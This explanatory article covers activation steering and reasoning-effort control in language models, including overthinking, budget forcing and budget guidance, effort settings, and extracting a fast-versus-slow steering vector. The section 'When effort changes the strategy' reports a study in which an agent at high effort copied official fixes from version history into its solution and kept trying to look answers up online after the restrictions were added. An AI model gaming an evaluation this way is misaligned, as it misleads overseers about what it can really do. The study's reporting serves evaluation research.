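# Activation steering for controlling reasoning effort and thinking mode in language models

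## Reasoning models, hidden states and steering vectors

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it generates text. A program adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state, which shifts the output toward some property, such as a warmer tone or a shorter argument. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. Researchers first used the method to control things like sentiment and topic. More recently, they have applied it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to make that work longer, shorter or more careful.

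### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out its reasoning. In many open models, one special token marks the start of this reasoning and another marks the end, and the text between them is called the thinking block. The model generates this block the same way it generates the answer. The block influences the answer because the model takes it in as part of the text so far.

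Reasoning models learn to write out their reasoning during training. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the training method that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. The model attempts mathematics and coding problems, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded kinds of output more likely. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, but this was enough for the model to start explaining its steps, backtracking and correcting itself. Because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, a correct answer received the same reward after 300 tokens as after 3,000.

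A longer thinking block takes longer to generate because each token needs another pass through the network, which can't begin until the previous token exists. Providers that charge by the token usually charge for thinking too, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. In *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of the problems, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%.

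### The tests

Most experiments on controlling reasoning draw on the same few tests.

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in its test set, that take a short series of elementary calculations.
- MATH-500 contains 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
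- GPQA Diamond contains 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems, and a solution counts only if the program passes the test cases.

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A rise from 43.3% to 46.7% is one more solved problem and may be noise. Researchers reduce the luck of a single attempt by sampling several responses to each question and averaging the results, which gives the score called Pass@1. For example, *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports using eight responses per question. Some noise remains because the average still covers only 30 problems.

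MATH-500 has a different weakness in that it leaves little room for improvement. The open models in Lin and colleagues' experiments, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, already scored between 92.9% and 97.4% on it without steering. An intervention can easily save tokens on this benchmark but can hardly show that it improves reasoning.

### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues without improving the answer. In an example that later papers often cite, from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. The model had the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, producing thirteen solutions. It counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and redid it in binary and in Roman numerals.

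The wasted share of a typical thinking block depends on how one measures it. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the model first reaches its eventual answer. They were studying early exit, which means ending the thinking block before the model would end it.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut each thinking block at many points, had the model answer 16 times from every cut, and located the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Across six open models and four groups of tests, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut, and answers from the complete block were 9 percentage points less accurate than answers from the cut. The 9-point gap is probably an overestimate, because choosing the highest of many noisy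 accuracy estimates favors those that are high by chance. A model also couldn't be stopped at that cut in practice, since finding it requires the correct answer.

The same measurements show that wasted tokens and lost accuracy are separate problems. On MATH-500, nearly 79% of the tokens came after the best stopping point, but continuing to the end lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, only about 61% came after that point, but continuing lowered accuracy by 17 points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses the term "harmful overthinking" only when further reasoning turns a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one. Shortening the reasoning saves tokens in both situations but improves accuracy only where such errors are common.

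Long reasoning can improve accuracy, especially on harder problems. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey et al., 2025) compared Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 97% to 100% on the easiest school problems, using about seven times as many words. It raised accuracy from 75% to 92% on GSM8K, and from 9% to 45% on the hardest date calculations, which involve counting days over long periods. Shortening every response by the same proportion would remove redundant reasoning, such as thirteen solutions to 2 + 3, but would also lose some of these gains.

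### Four meanings of "effort"

Reasoning effort usually means the number of tokens a model generates before it answers. Many products also have a setting of that name, with levels such as low, medium and high. But in this literature, the term refers to at least four quantities, which don't always change together.

The simplest measure of reasoning effort is the token count. Another is the style of the individual steps. Lin and colleagues distinguish fast reasoning, which is a short and direct derivation, from slow reasoning, which includes planning, repeated verification and changes of approach. Both can occur inside a thinking block.

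Effort can also mean how often the model checks itself. A rough way to measure this is to count the words that tend to introduce a second look. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports an average of 106 words of this sort per response in a set of 6,023 responses, with "wait" making up 37% of them. (The paper calls these words "thinking tokens". Other authors, Guan and colleagues among them, use that phrase for every token in the thinking block.)

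A hybrid model can answer with or without a thinking block, and its thinking mode is the setting that controls whether it opens one. Turning this mode off doesn't remove all reasoning. With thinking off, the model that Zhang and colleagues tested still wrote an average of 118 words per GSM8K problem, although a bare answer would be a single number.

Chen and colleagues found that two measures of effort moved in opposite directions as problems got harder. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B-Preview arrived at an explicit answer 3.7 times per response on average for problems at the two easiest levels and 3.0 times at the two hardest, while the number of tokens rose with difficulty. Many of the solutions after the first are checks, since the second often repeats the first one's method to confirm it. If a researcher reports only that an intervention "reduced effort by 30%", readers can't tell whether the model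 wrote terser steps or stopped checking its answers. The loss of checks is more worrying when the first answer is wrong.

### Layers, hidden states and logits

Steering acts on what happens between reading the text and choosing the next token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes this process step by step. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector it received. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Because each layer adds to a running total, researchers also call the sequence of these states the residual stream. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model used in many steering experiments, has 28 layers. In GPT-2-XL, an older model, each hidden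 state contains 1,600 numbers.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%.

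Steering is possible because some properties of text vary along a direction, a line through the space of hidden states, even though single numbers in a hidden state are often hard to interpret. The further a state lies along the line, the more of the property the text tends to have. In a classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Researchers can test for such a pattern with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property from hidden states.

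The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun distinguishes a weak version, that some features correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all do, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims. Steering needs only the weak version, and only for the property being steered. Experiments have to determine whether reasoning speed corresponds approximately to a direction.

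### The steering equation

The basic operation is one addition:

new state = old state + strength × vector

Steering applies the update h ← h + αv, where h is the hidden state at some layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the state in the opposite direction. A positive α makes reasoning faster in Lin and colleagues' work but slower in some other papers, so it is safer to speak of steering toward fast or slow reasoning.

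A toy model with two numbers in its hidden state shows the effect of steering. The state starts at (3, 1), and the vector toward fast reasoning is (0.6, 0.8). Steering with a strength of 2.5 adds (1.5, 2) to the state, giving (4.5, 3). The model's vocabulary has only two tokens, "Wait" and "So". The logit for "Wait" is the first number minus the second, and the logit for "So" is the second number.

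| Steering | Hidden state | Logit of "Wait" | Logit of "So" | Probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 2.5 toward fast | (4.5, 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 18% |
| 2.5 toward slow | (1.5, −1) | 2.5 | −1 | 97% |

The intervention changes the probability of "Wait" only indirectly, by moving the hidden state. In the toy model, it changes only the state's position along the steering vector, so anything the state encodes at right angles to that vector is unchanged.

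In real models, more layers usually come between the changed state and the logits, and they transform the state in ways that a simple sum can't predict. Directions for different properties also overlap. Braun cites the finding that steering a model toward positive sentiment unintentionally makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A vector toward fast reasoning could have similar side effects, such as making the model more confident as well as more concise.

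### Where the method came from

Researchers initially searched for steering vectors by optimisation, which was slow and had to be repeated for every vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtraction could be enough. Its method, activation addition, runs a model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the scaled difference while the model processes a new prompt. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds of contrast pairs, inputs that differ mainly in the property of interest, and averaged the differences. The resulting vector is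 a difference of means, the average state of one group minus the average state of the other, and was added at every token after the user's prompt. With a sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 welcomed a proposal to eat only dessert at every meal, while at strength −2 it advised against it. Larger strengths made the text worse. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made such techniques part of a wider programme of reading properties from hidden states and controlling them by changing those states. Lin and colleagues later used that framework to control the speed of reasoning.

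Later work suggests that the early demonstrations were somewhat optimistic. Braun studied 36 datasets of model behaviour and found that steering works more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour separate well along the vector. When they overlap, a single direction poorly approximates what the model encodes, and for some inputs steering has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds that the appropriate strength often varies a good deal between prompts. People often find it by generating full responses at a range of strengths and checking the results, and with a reasoning model each response can run to thousands of tokens.

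## Controlling reasoning effort with prompts, token limits and effort settings

Users can try to shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning without editing its hidden states. They can ask for this in the prompt, stop the thinking block at a fixed length, or choose an effort level offered by the model's developer. Steering is worth the extra trouble only if it works better than these controls or does something they can't.

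### Asking for shorter reasoning

The easiest control is an instruction such as "be concise". In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the length of the thinking block from a model's hidden states at the first thinking token. On MATH-500, the predicted lengths were longer after a prompt that encouraged long reasoning than after one that encouraged concise reasoning (p = 0.0028). The instruction therefore already affects the hidden states at the first thinking token. But these are predicted lengths, and the difference could be small despite being statistically significant.

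A prompt can be more exact by specifying a number of tokens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked two hybrid models to keep their thinking under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K problems and repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Model | Requested tokens | Tokens used (mean) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
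| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over the 256-token budget on 82.5% of the problems. Verma concludes that each model drifts toward a length that the problem determines, regardless of the budget in the prompt. This is slightly too strong, since quadrupling the requested budget lengthened Qwen3-8B's thinking by 70%, but the prompt was still too unreliable a way to limit costs.

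A larger budget didn't change accuracy by more than the variation between seeds. GSM8K is easy for these models and leaves them little to gain, so a larger budget might still help on harder problems.

The test also doesn't show how well a model would follow a requested budget if it had been trained on such requests. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3's own budget feature interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out, so it doesn't depend on the model reading a number. The paper also cites work that trains models to satisfy explicit length limits. Models trained this way might follow a requested budget much more closely. Verma tried gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with trained effort levels, but couldn't count its reasoning tokens directly and left it out.

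### Cutting the thinking short, or prolonging it

A hard cap on output tokens is always enforced, but it may cut the model off before it answers. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 on average and accuracy was 8.4%. OpenAI's documentation warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, so the user pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

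Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025), avoids empty responses. A program counts the thinking tokens and, when they reach the budget, inserts the end-of-thinking token, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

The method can also prolong reasoning. If the model generates the end-of-thinking token too early, the program replaces it with "Wait", and the model then tends to recheck its work. This guarantees more tokens but not better answers, because the model may overthink.

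Cutting reasoning off at a token limit can lower accuracy by interrupting a calculation. Li and colleagues applied budget forcing to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 2024 AIME, and accuracy fell from 36.7% with full thinking to 16.7% with a little under half the tokens. The same model scored 23.3% when they replaced its thinking block with a one-sentence statement that it had finished thinking. Interrupted reasoning therefore did worse than almost no reasoning, although the difference was two problems out of 30. On MATH-500, where more solutions fit within the budget, budget forcing scored 86.0%, compared with 74.8% for the one-sentence block.

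### Budget guidance

Li and colleagues proposed budget guidance as a gentler alternative. Instead of waiting for the budget to run out, it makes the model more likely to choose tokens that lead to a timely finish. The method follows from Bayes' rule:

P(token, given the budget) ∝ P(token) × P(thinking ends within the budget, given that token)

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary probability for the next token. The second comes from a predictor, a small network that reads the latest token's hidden states from all layers. For every token in the vocabulary, the predictor outputs a probability distribution over the remaining length of the thinking block. This is a Gamma distribution over the logarithm of the length, which takes only two numbers to describe. The program multiplies the two factors and rescales the results to sum to 1.

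Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 70% and "So" 30%. The predictor estimates a 10% chance of finishing within the budget after "Wait" and a 60% chance after "So". Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of finishing gives 0.07 and 0.18, which rescale to 28% and 72%, making "So" more likely. With a large budget, both chances of finishing would be close to 100% and the original probabilities would hardly change.

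The adjustment happens only at the start of each paragraph, where the model is usually least certain how to continue, and adds 0.6% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model needs no training, but training the predictor for the 7-billion-parameter model took 15 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the average number of thinking tokens in brackets. TableBench contains questions about numerical tables.

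| Test | Full thinking | Budget forcing | Budget guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.6% (2,598) | 86.0% (1,547) | 88.2% (1,329) |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% (4,446) | 16.7% (2,015) | 33.3% (2,046) |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% (5,838) | 39.9% (1,895) | 49.0% (1,704) |
| TableBench | 37.0% (906) | 22.4% (379) | 26.7% (381) |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.9% (3,509) | 28.8% (1,135) | 29.4% (1,138) |

Guidance was more accurate than forcing on every test at a similar length, even though the predictor was trained only on mathematics. Shortening the reasoning with guidance still reduced accuracy. The model lost 10 points on TableBench, and Qwen3-8B fell from 73.3% to 50.0% on AIME when guidance reduced its thinking from 13,660 tokens to 3,981. Each AIME score comes from one response per problem, so the gap between 16.7% and 33.3% is five problems.

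The budget changes the style of the reasoning as well as its length. In an algebra example from Li and colleagues, a model given a budget of 300 tokens factored the denominator, found the asymptotes and stopped after 260 tokens. Given 600, it wrote 602 tokens, hesitated several times, double-checked its work at the end and reached the same answer. Across MATH-500, words such as "wait" became rarer as the budget shrank. Steering toward fast reasoning has a similar effect, but it changes the hidden states, whereas budget guidance only reads them and then adjusts the next-token probabilities.

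### Effort settings in current models

Most users of commercial models control reasoning with a named setting. OpenAI lists seven levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. Each model accepts only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none". Anthropic's documentation page for its Claude models, *Effort*, lists five levels from low to max. The default is high on most of these models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

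In current Claude models, the effort setting works together with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether and how long to think before answering. Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which describes older Claude models, the model almost always thinks at high effort but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and a separate parameter sets the hard limit on output.

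The effort setting applies in principle to everything the model writes, including tool calls and the visible answer. But Anthropic notes that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, and recommends using the prompt to control length. Users may therefore need to control the thinking and the answer separately.

The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic warns of this for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and differences between companies' models can be larger. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how models interpret context-dependent words, found that average reasoning tokens never fell as a model's effort level rose. But Claude Opus 4.6 peaked at 1,076 tokens per trial, at max effort, while GPT-5.2 peaked at 7,611, at xhigh.

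According to Anthropic, setting effort to high, the default, gives exactly the same behaviour as leaving it out. But when Moon (2026) compared the two on Claude Sonnet 5 in *The Price of Thinking*, with five calls for each of 30 AIME problems, calls that explicitly requested high effort cost about one cent more on average, with an interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. The result covers one model, one test and one collection date, and it doesn't establish the cause of the difference.

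### How training gives the levels their meaning

A word like "low" controls reasoning only if training has connected it to shorter reasoning. Sun and colleagues summarise the different methods developers have disclosed for doing this. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the system prompt. DeepSeek trained separate versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties, then trained one model to reproduce the behaviour of all of them. Moonshot penalised Kimi K3 during training when it exceeded a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its open model Inkling a numerical effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised it for each token.

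A simple reward of this last kind would be 1 for a correct answer minus a penalty for every token, with a larger penalty at low effort. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token at low effort and 0.00001 at high effort, and that checking an answer takes 2,000 tokens and raises the chance of being correct by 5 percentage points. Checking then adds 0.05 to the expected reward before the token penalty. That penalty is 0.2 at low effort, so training discourages checking, but only 0.02 at high effort, so training encourages it. The model gradually learns to check more when the input specifies high effort.

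Such a reward acts on averages over many problems. As Sun and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that a higher setting will do at least as well as a lower one on any particular question.

### What higher effort buys

Higher effort helps when a problem needs many steps. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic questions of increasing size. At the largest size, accuracy rose from 64.5% at low effort to 85.0% at medium and 94.0% at high, while reasoning grew from about 3,600 tokens to 15,100. But on logically equivalent versions of the same questions, high effort reached only 65.0%.

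A model that already does well has less to gain from a higher effort setting. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Between the lowest and highest settings, the small GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5 rose only from 95.0% to 95.6%, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found similarly small changes when GPT-5.2 went from medium to xhigh, with its score rising 2.3 points on AIME 2025 and falling 0.5 on LiveCodeBench. Differences this small could easily be noise.

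The broadest comparison is the October 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which tested eight models, four proprietary and four open-weight, at nearly all their effort levels on four benchmarks. Two were question sets, AIME 2026 with ten attempts per problem and GPQA Diamond with four. The other two tested agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. Terminal-Bench contains 89 command-line tasks. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix real software projects, and the researchers used 44 of its tasks. They ran each agent task only once per effort level because of the expense.

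The table below shows some of the accuracies, in per cent. The last column is for the highest effort level tested, which was xhigh for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 and max for the others.

| Model and benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME 2026 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
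| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | 37.1 |

More effort usually meant higher accuracy on the question sets. Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception, since it did better with thinking disabled than at low effort. This may be because disabling thinking left the effort parameter at its high default, so the model could still reason at length in its visible answer.

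On the agent tasks, models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

Failures at high effort on tasks the model solved at low effort aren't evidence that extra reasoning makes a given task harder, because chance alone can produce them. If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either level, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort in 16% of single-run comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). Sun and colleagues checked this with another software benchmark that had four runs per task, and found such reversals at rates comparable to chance. Users still can't count on high effort to solve everything that low effort solves.

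The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level, so extra effort could not have added successes. On Terminal-Bench, xhigh still cost 2.5 times as much as low for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest cost ratio between levels in the study was 42. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level, which is consistent with these results. The setting seems to multiply the amount of reasoning, so an easy task takes fewer tokens than a hard one but more than it needs.

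### When effort changes the strategy

Higher effort can also change how a model solves a task. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include the project's version history, which sometimes contains the fix that the agent is supposed to write. GPT-5.6 Sol read this reference fix on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. Sun and colleagues describe one case in which the agent at xhigh wrote its own solution, then searched the history, found the official fix and overwrote its file with it. With reasoning set to none, the same model solved that task from the description and the code, at about a fifth of the cost.

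The researchers then removed the history and restricted internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked the attempts. Its success rate had risen from 61.4% at low to 77.3% at xhigh in the original environment, but it was 59.1% at both levels in the corrected one.

With 44 tasks and one run each, this comparison can't rule out a moderate real benefit. The scoring also counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, which could penalise high effort. Some other models did improve with higher effort in the corrected environment. Kimi K3, for example, went from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max. Still, neither a token count nor an accuracy score from the original environment would have shown the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour.

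Agents at higher effort also check their work more. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so more checks didn't necessarily fix a bad solution.

### Choosing effort for each task or step

If some tasks need high effort and others don't, a system could choose the effort level for each task. Sun and colleagues first let the models pick a level after reading the task description, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

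A simpler policy worked better. It starts at the lowest effort level and retries at the highest if the result fails a check. For every model and benchmark, its success rate matched or beat that of always using the highest level. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. However, the policy needs a reliable way to check answers, which the benchmarks provide and most real tasks don't. It also gets a second attempt that the constant policy lacks. When the researchers allowed two high-effort attempts on a separate software benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.9% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for low followed by high, but the two high-effort attempts cost about 1.6 times as much.

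An agent's task can also mix easy steps, such as opening a known web address, with steps that may take a lot of thought, such as finding the right page on a complicated site. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a router, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, to choose low, medium or high effort for the main model, gpt-oss-20b. The router reads the history of the task and makes this choice before each step.

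To label how much effort each step required, the researchers collected successful runs and tried every step three times at each effort level. The label was normally the lowest level that reproduced the correct action all three times. The router first learned from these labels, then trained by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, with a reward of 5 for success and a penalty that depended on the effort it chose. The penalty applied only to successful runs, because otherwise the router could have improved its score by failing hard tasks with little effort.

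On the retail tasks of TAU-Bench, an agent handling customer requests solved 54.8% of tasks at constant high effort and 35.0% at constant low effort. With the fully trained router, it solved 58.5% and used 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens than at constant high effort. With GPT-5 as the router, prompted but not specially trained, it solved 40.0%. Self-selection also failed in Sun and colleagues' study. Together, these results suggest that general ability is not enough to judge how much effort a step needs, and that a router has to learn this from the main model's successes and failures.

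The airline tasks are less favourable to routing. Constant high effort solved 38.0% of them, and constant medium effort solved 42.0%. The router also solved 42.0%, but used 133,000 reasoning tokens, compared with 98,000 for constant medium effort. A user who tested the three constant levels would have found a setting that matched the router's accuracy with fewer tokens.

Providers store the processed form of earlier text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic explains that changing the main effort setting between steps can invalidate this stored text because the setting is part of the prompt. Newer Claude models avoid the problem by accepting a change of effort in a later message, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar feature. These changes still take effect only between responses or steps, so if a difficulty appears halfway through a thinking block, the router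 can't respond to it until the next step.

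## Extracting a direction that separates fast from slow reasoning

To steer reasoning speed, researchers need a vector that points from slow reasoning toward fast reasoning. They get one by running a model on examples of both and comparing the hidden states. The vector also includes any other property that consistently differs between the two groups, so it depends heavily on the choice of examples.

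### The opening word

Lin and colleagues found that the first words of the thinking block are a convenient way to collect examples of fast and slow reasoning. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 100 shortest responses to MATH-500, which averaged 262.5 tokens, with its 100 longest, which averaged 24,389. The shortest typically began with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright".

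This pattern alone doesn't show that the opening word affects the length, because easy questions might lead to both a short response and a plain opening. The researchers therefore inserted "To" immediately after the start-of-thinking token and let the model continue from there. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model and its 32-billion-parameter version on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, with and without the inserted word. On average, inserting "To" cut the number of tokens by a factor of 5.4 for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger one. The questions were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the change.

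The models kept only 60% and 68% of their original accuracy. After "To", they switched from slow to fast reasoning and wrote the kind of solution an ordinary chat model gives.

Lin and colleagues say the reason for this effect is unclear. The models may have learned two styles from two kinds of text. Both models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. "To" may be a typical start for the textbook-style solutions they saw before this fine-tuning, and "Okay" for R1's long reasoning.

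Inserting "To" offers only two reasoning speeds and lowers accuracy a lot, but it lets researchers get a fast and a slow response to the same question from the same model.

### The recipe

Lin and colleagues turn such responses into a steering vector in six steps:

1. Sample a fast and a slow response to each of the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, the collection that MATH-500 also comes from.
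2. Keep the pairs in which both responses are correct, which leaves about 6,000.
3. Split each thinking block into steps at the blank lines. Keep the first two steps of the fast one, and cut the slow one after the step that brings it closest to the same length.
4. Run the model on the question followed by each shortened text, and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
5. For 4,000 randomly chosen pairs, subtract one state from the other. In half of the pairs this is fast minus slow, and in the other half slow minus fast.
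6. At each layer, find the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. If it points toward slow reasoning, multiply it by −1.

The researchers test the component on the remaining 2,000 pairs. They compute each pair's difference in both orders, fast minus slow and slow minus fast, and classify each result by the sign of its dot product with the component. A positive dot product means that the difference points toward fast reasoning. In the models' later layers, this classification is close to 100% accurate.

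Pairing responses to the same question removes most of what the hidden states encode about the topic, because that information is the same in both states and cancels in the subtraction. Keeping only correct responses prevents the vector from pointing partly toward making mistakes, since fast responses are wrong more often.

The cuts in step 3 need more explanation. Lin and colleagues give three reasons for reading the hidden state a little way into the reasoning:

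- At the first token, the difference might reflect little more than the two words "To" and "Alright".
- At the end of the thinking block, the state might encode that the reasoning is over. A vector containing this signal could make the model stop early when a program adds it at every token.
- Hidden states also encode how far into the text a token is, and texts of similar length cancel this out. Comparing a complete fast response with an equally long piece of a slow one would meet the length requirement, but the slow piece would break off in the middle of the work.

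Matching the lengths of the two texts only partly matches their stage of reasoning. In one example pair, the problem is to find the greatest integer *x* for which the absolute value of 6*x*² − 47*x* + 15 is prime. By the end of its two steps, the fast text has reached the numbers needed to factor the expression, while the slow text has restated the question, explained what a prime number is, and begun to discuss whether factoring might help. This difference is hard to avoid because fast reasoning partly means getting further in the same number of tokens.

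The researchers also tested vectors read from other positions, using the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond. Without steering, the model scored 46.6% with 6,189 tokens. The table gives the accuracy with each vector, and the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Where the state was read | Toward slow, strength 6 | Toward slow, strength 4 | Toward fast, strength 4 | Toward fast, strength 8 |
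|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the shortened text | 49.2% (8,277) | 48.3% (7,732) | 47.8% (5,016) | 44.8% (3,712) |
| First token | 47.9% (7,521) | 47.5% (7,093) | 46.7% (5,693) | 47.2% (4,872) |
| End of the whole thinking block | 48.3% (7,205) | 47.0% (6,661) | 47.7% (5,955) | 46.1% (5,326) |

The vector from the shortened text changed the length most at every strength, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it generally works best. However, the first-token vector may only need a larger strength to have the same effect. At strength 8 toward fast, it gave 47.2% with 4,872 tokens, about the same as the shortened-text vector at strength 4.

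The researchers worried that the vector from the end of the thinking block would cause early stopping. The averages show no sign of this, since that vector shortened the reasoning least. Perhaps the signal for "the reasoning is over" mostly cancels because both texts in a pair have reached their end.

### Why half the differences are reversed

The researchers know which response is fast, but they still need to reverse the order of some subtractions in step 5 because they use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the component. PCA first subtracts the average from all the data points and then finds the direction in which they vary most. If every difference pointed toward fast reasoning, their shared direction would be the average, and PCA would remove it in the first step.

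The following example has four pairs, and each hidden state has only two numbers. The first number encodes speed, and the second encodes something unrelated, such as how much notation the text contains.

| Pair | Slow state | Fast state | Fast minus slow | With pairs 3 and 4 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 5) | (4, 3) | (4, −2) | (4, −2) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (6, 2) | (4, 1) | (−4, −1) |
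| 4 | (1, 4) | (5, 3) | (4, −1) | (−4, 1) |

The difference of means is the average of the fourth column, (4, 0), which points along the speed axis. PCA on the same column would subtract this average and leave (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These vary only in the second number, so the first principal component would be (0, 1), which is unrelated to speed.

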